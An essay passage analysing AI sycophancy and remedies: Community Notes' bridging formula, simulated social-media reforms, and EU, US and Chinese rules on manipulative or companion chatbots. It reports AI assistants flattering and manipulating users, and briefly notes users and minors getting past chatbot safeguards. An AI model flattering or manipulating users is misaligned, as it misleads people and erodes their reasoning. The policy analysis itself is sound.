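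Loyalty to the user also differs from loyalty to the public. A loyal assistant would warn the shopkeeper about his figure if the cyclist was likely to expose it. If nobody was likely to notice, staying silent might give him a better chance of winning. The duty would therefore have to include honesty towards third parties, just as lawyers have a duty to be honest with a court.

### Advertising and switching

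A limit on advertising would reduce what a developer earns from each extra conversation. But a developer could evade a narrow ban by taking a commission on purchases, and a subscription business would still gain from flattery that made people renew. A ban would also remove money that pays for free access. Nobody has yet shown that advertising makes answers more flattering, so the case is stronger for first requiring companies to let researchers compare accounts with and without ads.

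If users could switch AI services more easily, companies that annoyed them would lose more customers. European data protection law already gives people the right to move personal data they have provided from one company to another in a machine-readable form. Evidence from the telephone industry suggests that such rights can strengthen competition. The economist Brian Viard found that AT&T cut its prices for toll-free services once American businesses could take their numbers to a rival.

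But people notice a lower price more easily than a more candid answer. If users enjoy flattery, easier switching makes flattery more profitable, because a flattering firm can win customers from its rivals faster. Easier switching would help candid developers mainly if people could also see trustworthy sycophancy scores. Moving a user's profile also carries a risk, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agreed inappropriately more often when given one.

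### Community Notes and agreement across divides

Social media companies have spent longer trying to fix a similar problem, because their feeds rewarded posts that attracted attention, including false ones. Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter), lets volunteers write short corrections and other volunteers rate them. It looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful, since a simple vote would let the larger political side decide which notes are published. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik and colleagues, 2022), named after the system's pilot version, introduced this approach.

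*Two Fault Lines* (2026) gives the formula that predicts how a user u will rate a note n:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and i_u is how generous the rater is. The two f terms place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the system learns from past ratings rather than stated politics. Their product is high when the note fits the rater's viewpoint. The term i_n is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint, and X publishes a note when i_n is high enough.

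Suppose 80 drivers and 20 cyclists rate two notes about the bus lane as helpful (1) or unhelpful (0). Drivers have a viewpoint of +1 and cyclists −1, μ is 0.2, and everyone is equally generous in their ratings.

| Note | Drivers who find it helpful | Cyclists who find it helpful | All raters | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bus lanes always ruin shops" | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.3 |
| "This trade figure predates the proposal" | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.5 |

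The slogan wins a simple vote. But the formula fits its ratings as 0.2 + 0.3, plus or minus 0.4 for viewpoint, while the correction's ratings fit without a viewpoint term. X's basic cut-off for i_n has been 0.40, so only the correction would appear. The real system also penalises large values, more heavily for i_n than for the viewpoint terms, so it attributes high ratings to shared politics where possible.

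The published notes seem to be accurate. A 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA checked 205 notes about Covid vaccines and found 97% entirely accurate. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) cites several studies in which crowds matched experts, and others in which people of all political views trusted community notes more than labels from a central fact-checker. But volunteers often rely on professional fact-checkers as sources, so the crowd cannot fully replace them.

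According to *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026), the system covers more posts than professional fact-checkers do, and works faster. It also reduces reposting and belief in false claims on both sides of politics. But it is still slow compared with the spread of a viral post. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a note cut a post's later reposts by about 46% but its total reposts by only about 12%, because most of the reposting happened before the note appeared.

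The programme's other weakness is reach, since only about one in ten proposed notes becomes public. *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter* (2022) examined pilot data in which 15,445 notes had received 86,924 ratings, an average of 5.6 each. At the time, a note needed at least five ratings to get a verdict. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) argues that raters' reluctance to make an effort still threatens the programme.

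The rating system is also open to manipulation. People who pretended to hold the opposite view for long enough could make a partisan note seem to have support from both sides, and *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes an algorithm meant to resist such attacks. X also uses a single scale of viewpoints, so a note could appeal to people at both ends and still divide people in some way the scale doesn't capture. And if one side rejects every correction of its own claims, accurate notes on those claims will never appear.

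Developers could use the same principle in preference training by rewarding an answer only when people who usually disagree both rate it well. Flattery that pleased only one side would then no longer raise the score, much as a draft that pleases only one side loses votes in the Habermas Machine. But conversations with assistants are private, so two people rarely see the same answer, and a developer would have to pay a varied group of raters to judge shared examples. Answers that please everyone might also be bland and alike.

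### Simulated reforms of social media

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) used a simulation to test whether better algorithms would fix social media's problems, as they should if algorithms were the main cause. The language model GPT-4o-mini simulated 500 users with traits drawn from an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, these users wrote posts about news headlines, reposted other users' posts and chose whom to follow. Each timeline had ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five popular ones from accounts the user didn't follow.

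The simulated platform soon showed familiar problems. About 92% of follows were between users in the same political camp, the top tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers, and more partisan users got slightly more attention. Larooij and Törnberg then tested six reforms, running the simulation five times for each.

| Reform | Followers of the most-followed user | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | – |
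| Show strangers' posts newest first | 56 | Partisan users gained more attention |
| Favour less popular posts | 132 | No measurable change in political sorting |
| Show more posts from the other side | 188 | Little change |
| Favour posts scored high for empathy and reasoning | 168 | Follows within a camp fell to about 87%; partisan users lost attention, but attention was slightly more concentrated |
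| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | More following and reposting |
| Hide biographies | 192 | Little change |

No reform solved all three problems, and some made one of them worse. Larooij and Törnberg suspect that the root cause is a feedback loop between reposting and following, rather than ranking. People repost what provokes them, they find new accounts through reposts, and the accounts they follow determine what they see next.

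The simulation supports a weaker conclusion than this. Larooij and Törnberg say the problems arose without recommendation algorithms, but half of every timeline in the basic version consisted of popular posts from strangers. Showing those posts newest first cut the Gini coefficient for followers, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.83 to 0.51, so ranking by popularity had caused much of the inequality. They also treat their results as upper limits on what reform could achieve, although the four changes to recommendations affected only half of each timeline. The simulated users were language models, which may imitate partisans crudely. Two other models produced the same patterns, but they could share that fault. Larooij and Törnberg describe the findings as a starting point and accept that such simulations are hard to validate.

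A newer simulation had more hopeful results. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), which has a co-author at Meta, gave 13,835 simulated users real posts from X and tried three ways of promoting verified news. All three increased engagement with news, and moving it to the top of the feed worked best. The researchers checked one method, adding more news, against an experiment on people and found similar effects. They reported no such check for the method that worked best. Getting people to engage with news is also an easier goal than making them less divided.

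Experiments on real users fall between these two. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. People spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts lower in volunteers' X feeds. After ten days, the volunteers' feelings towards the other party had warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale. Changing a feed can help a little if it targets the right content.

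Chat assistants should be easier to reform than social media platforms in some ways. The loop that Larooij and Törnberg describe depends on users reposting and following one another, which they don't do in a private conversation. The developer's model also writes every answer, so retraining it changes what all users read, whereas a platform can only rearrange what people post. For the same reason, a developer will find it harder to argue that somebody else is responsible for the content. But a false answer is harder to correct than a false post, because only the user sees it.

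### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest ban on manipulative AI. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It covers systems that distort behaviour even if the developer did not intend them to. National authorities enforce the ban, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

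That is large enough to influence any developer's decisions, but ordinary flattery would rarely meet all the conditions. The shopkeeper's assistant didn't clearly use a manipulative technique, and an overconfident letter is hardly significant harm. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes further in one way, because developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, including of large populations, before release. This comes close to a release test, though each developer does much of the testing itself.

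American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide and requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is not human whenever a reasonable person might think it was. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

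Neither law limits flattery. An earlier draft of the California bill would have restricted rewards designed to keep people chatting, but legislators removed that provision. The required reminders are cheap for companies to provide, and the evidence that they work is weak, since Cheng and colleagues found that labelling a reply as coming from AI did not reduce its influence.

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). In the letter, the attorneys general (2025) warned that sycophantic and "delusional" outputs might already break state laws against defective products and deceptive practices. They gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to 16 safeguards, including tests before release, recalls of dangerous models,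 public logs of incidents, and outside evaluators who can publish without the company's approval.

Several of the demands concern incentives inside the company. The attorneys general want firms to separate safety decisions from revenue decisions, and to judge executives on safety as well as growth. Georgetown Law (2025) had published much the same proposals a month earlier, and had also proposed that executives' pay should not reward sycophantic designs that keep users coming back. Outsiders would find these changes hard to verify, since a company can move its safety team to a separate department and still overrule it.

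The letter also demands that companies train raters to recognise sycophancy, which would address the problem only if human feedback were the cause. Such training would not have prevented the increase in sycophancy that Blank and colleagues found in OLMo 3, because other models had written the preference data. The letter could also discourage openness. Its definition of sycophancy borrows phrases from OpenAI's own account of the GPT-4o update, and a company whose disclosures are quoted in a legal warning may publish less next time. Compulsory reporting would reduce that problem, because honest companies would no longer be the only ones disclosing their failures.

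The letter's force depends on the threat of lawsuits because it is not an order. Kentucky, one of the states that signed it, sued Character.AI in January 2026, but over harm to children rather than flattery itself.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China has gone furthest in regulating how a chatbot treats its user, with measures on human-like AI services that took effect on 15 July 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Chinese policy discussions often cited the American case against Character.AI. In City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 8 forbids pandering to users so excessively that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer, as well as psychological manipulation that leads them into unreasonable decisions. Article 10 bars providers from making addiction or the replacement of human contact a goal of the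 service.

Providers must remind people of the time after every two hours of continuous use and let them leave easily, and they must not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. They must submit a safety assessment when they launch a service or reach a million registered users. The assessment covers training data, time spent and complaints, but the listed items don't include how often the system panders.

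The rules also leave out most of the conversations that matter for public reasoning. They apply to services that offer sustained emotional interaction and exclude question-answering, office and education tools that don't offer it. An assistant could therefore praise the shopkeeper's letter without breaking the rules. Dong and Wang (2026) complain in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the rules define their central concepts and the companies they regulate too loosely.

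Ordinary fines are small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health is harmed. Regulators' power to suspend a service is the serious threat, and companies responded before they had to. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that ByteDance and Alibaba were withdrawing user-created characters from their assistants ahead of the deadline. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Koniec z miłością do chatbota?*, Tencent did the same and one companion app, Miaoshi, closed completely, while dedicated apps such as Xingye continued with tighter controls.

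The rules changed products within weeks, but companies mostly removed features rather than making the products more candid. Some users got around the restrictions. Rzeczpospolita describes a doctoral student who reaches an American model through a private interface and a VPN, which hides her location. *New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions*, in the state-run Global Times, reports that some minors had found ways past the safeguards. One 16-year-old instead stopped using his chatbot after it lost its characters. None of these reports measures whether people became less dependent or reasoned better.

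### Who decides what counts as good reasoning?

Article 8, which forbids pandering, also forbids content that violates "core socialist values", and Article 11 requires training data to conform to them. A government that can ban chatbots from flattering users can also ban them from contradicting the government. John Stuart Mill raised a similar objection to state education in *On Liberty* (1859), calling it "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another". A state standard for AI assistants could reach adults as well as children.

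Condorcet's arithmetic applies even when the authority means well. If a mistaken official view were built into every assistant, all users would get the same error, so a rule against sycophancy could increase homogenisation.

People also disagree about what good reasoning requires. One regulator might want assistants to give both sides of every dispute, while another might call that false balance. Even a fair-minded official has to decide whether an assistant's support for a user's plan is flattery or a sound assessment.

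In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Models must be truthful when people ask for facts or analysis, and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be neutral, so developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order changes developers' incentives because those who fail to comply could lose federal contracts.

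Supporters of the order argue that a government may choose what it buys, and that developers had already distorted their products. The order cites an AI system that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders in its images. There is also evidence that people in both parties share the concern. When Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked Americans to judge models' answers to political questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw most models as leaning left.

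Critics answer that the order itself isn't neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological "dogma" and gives no example from the right. Senator Edward Markey urged AI companies to resist it on free-speech grounds. Companies may also find it cheaper to train one model for everyone, so a rule for federal offices could affect what the shopkeeper reads. The order advises caution about regulating AI in the private market, as supporters can point out, but it can't control this side effect.

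Both sides might accept the order's least controversial provision, which lets a vendor meet the neutrality principle's openness requirement by disclosing its model's standing instructions, specifications or test results, without handing over the model. If such disclosures were public, the shopkeeper and the cyclist could see how developers had told their assistants to behave, and outside researchers could test whether the assistants behaved that way. Officials would not have to decide which answers about the bus lane were balanced.
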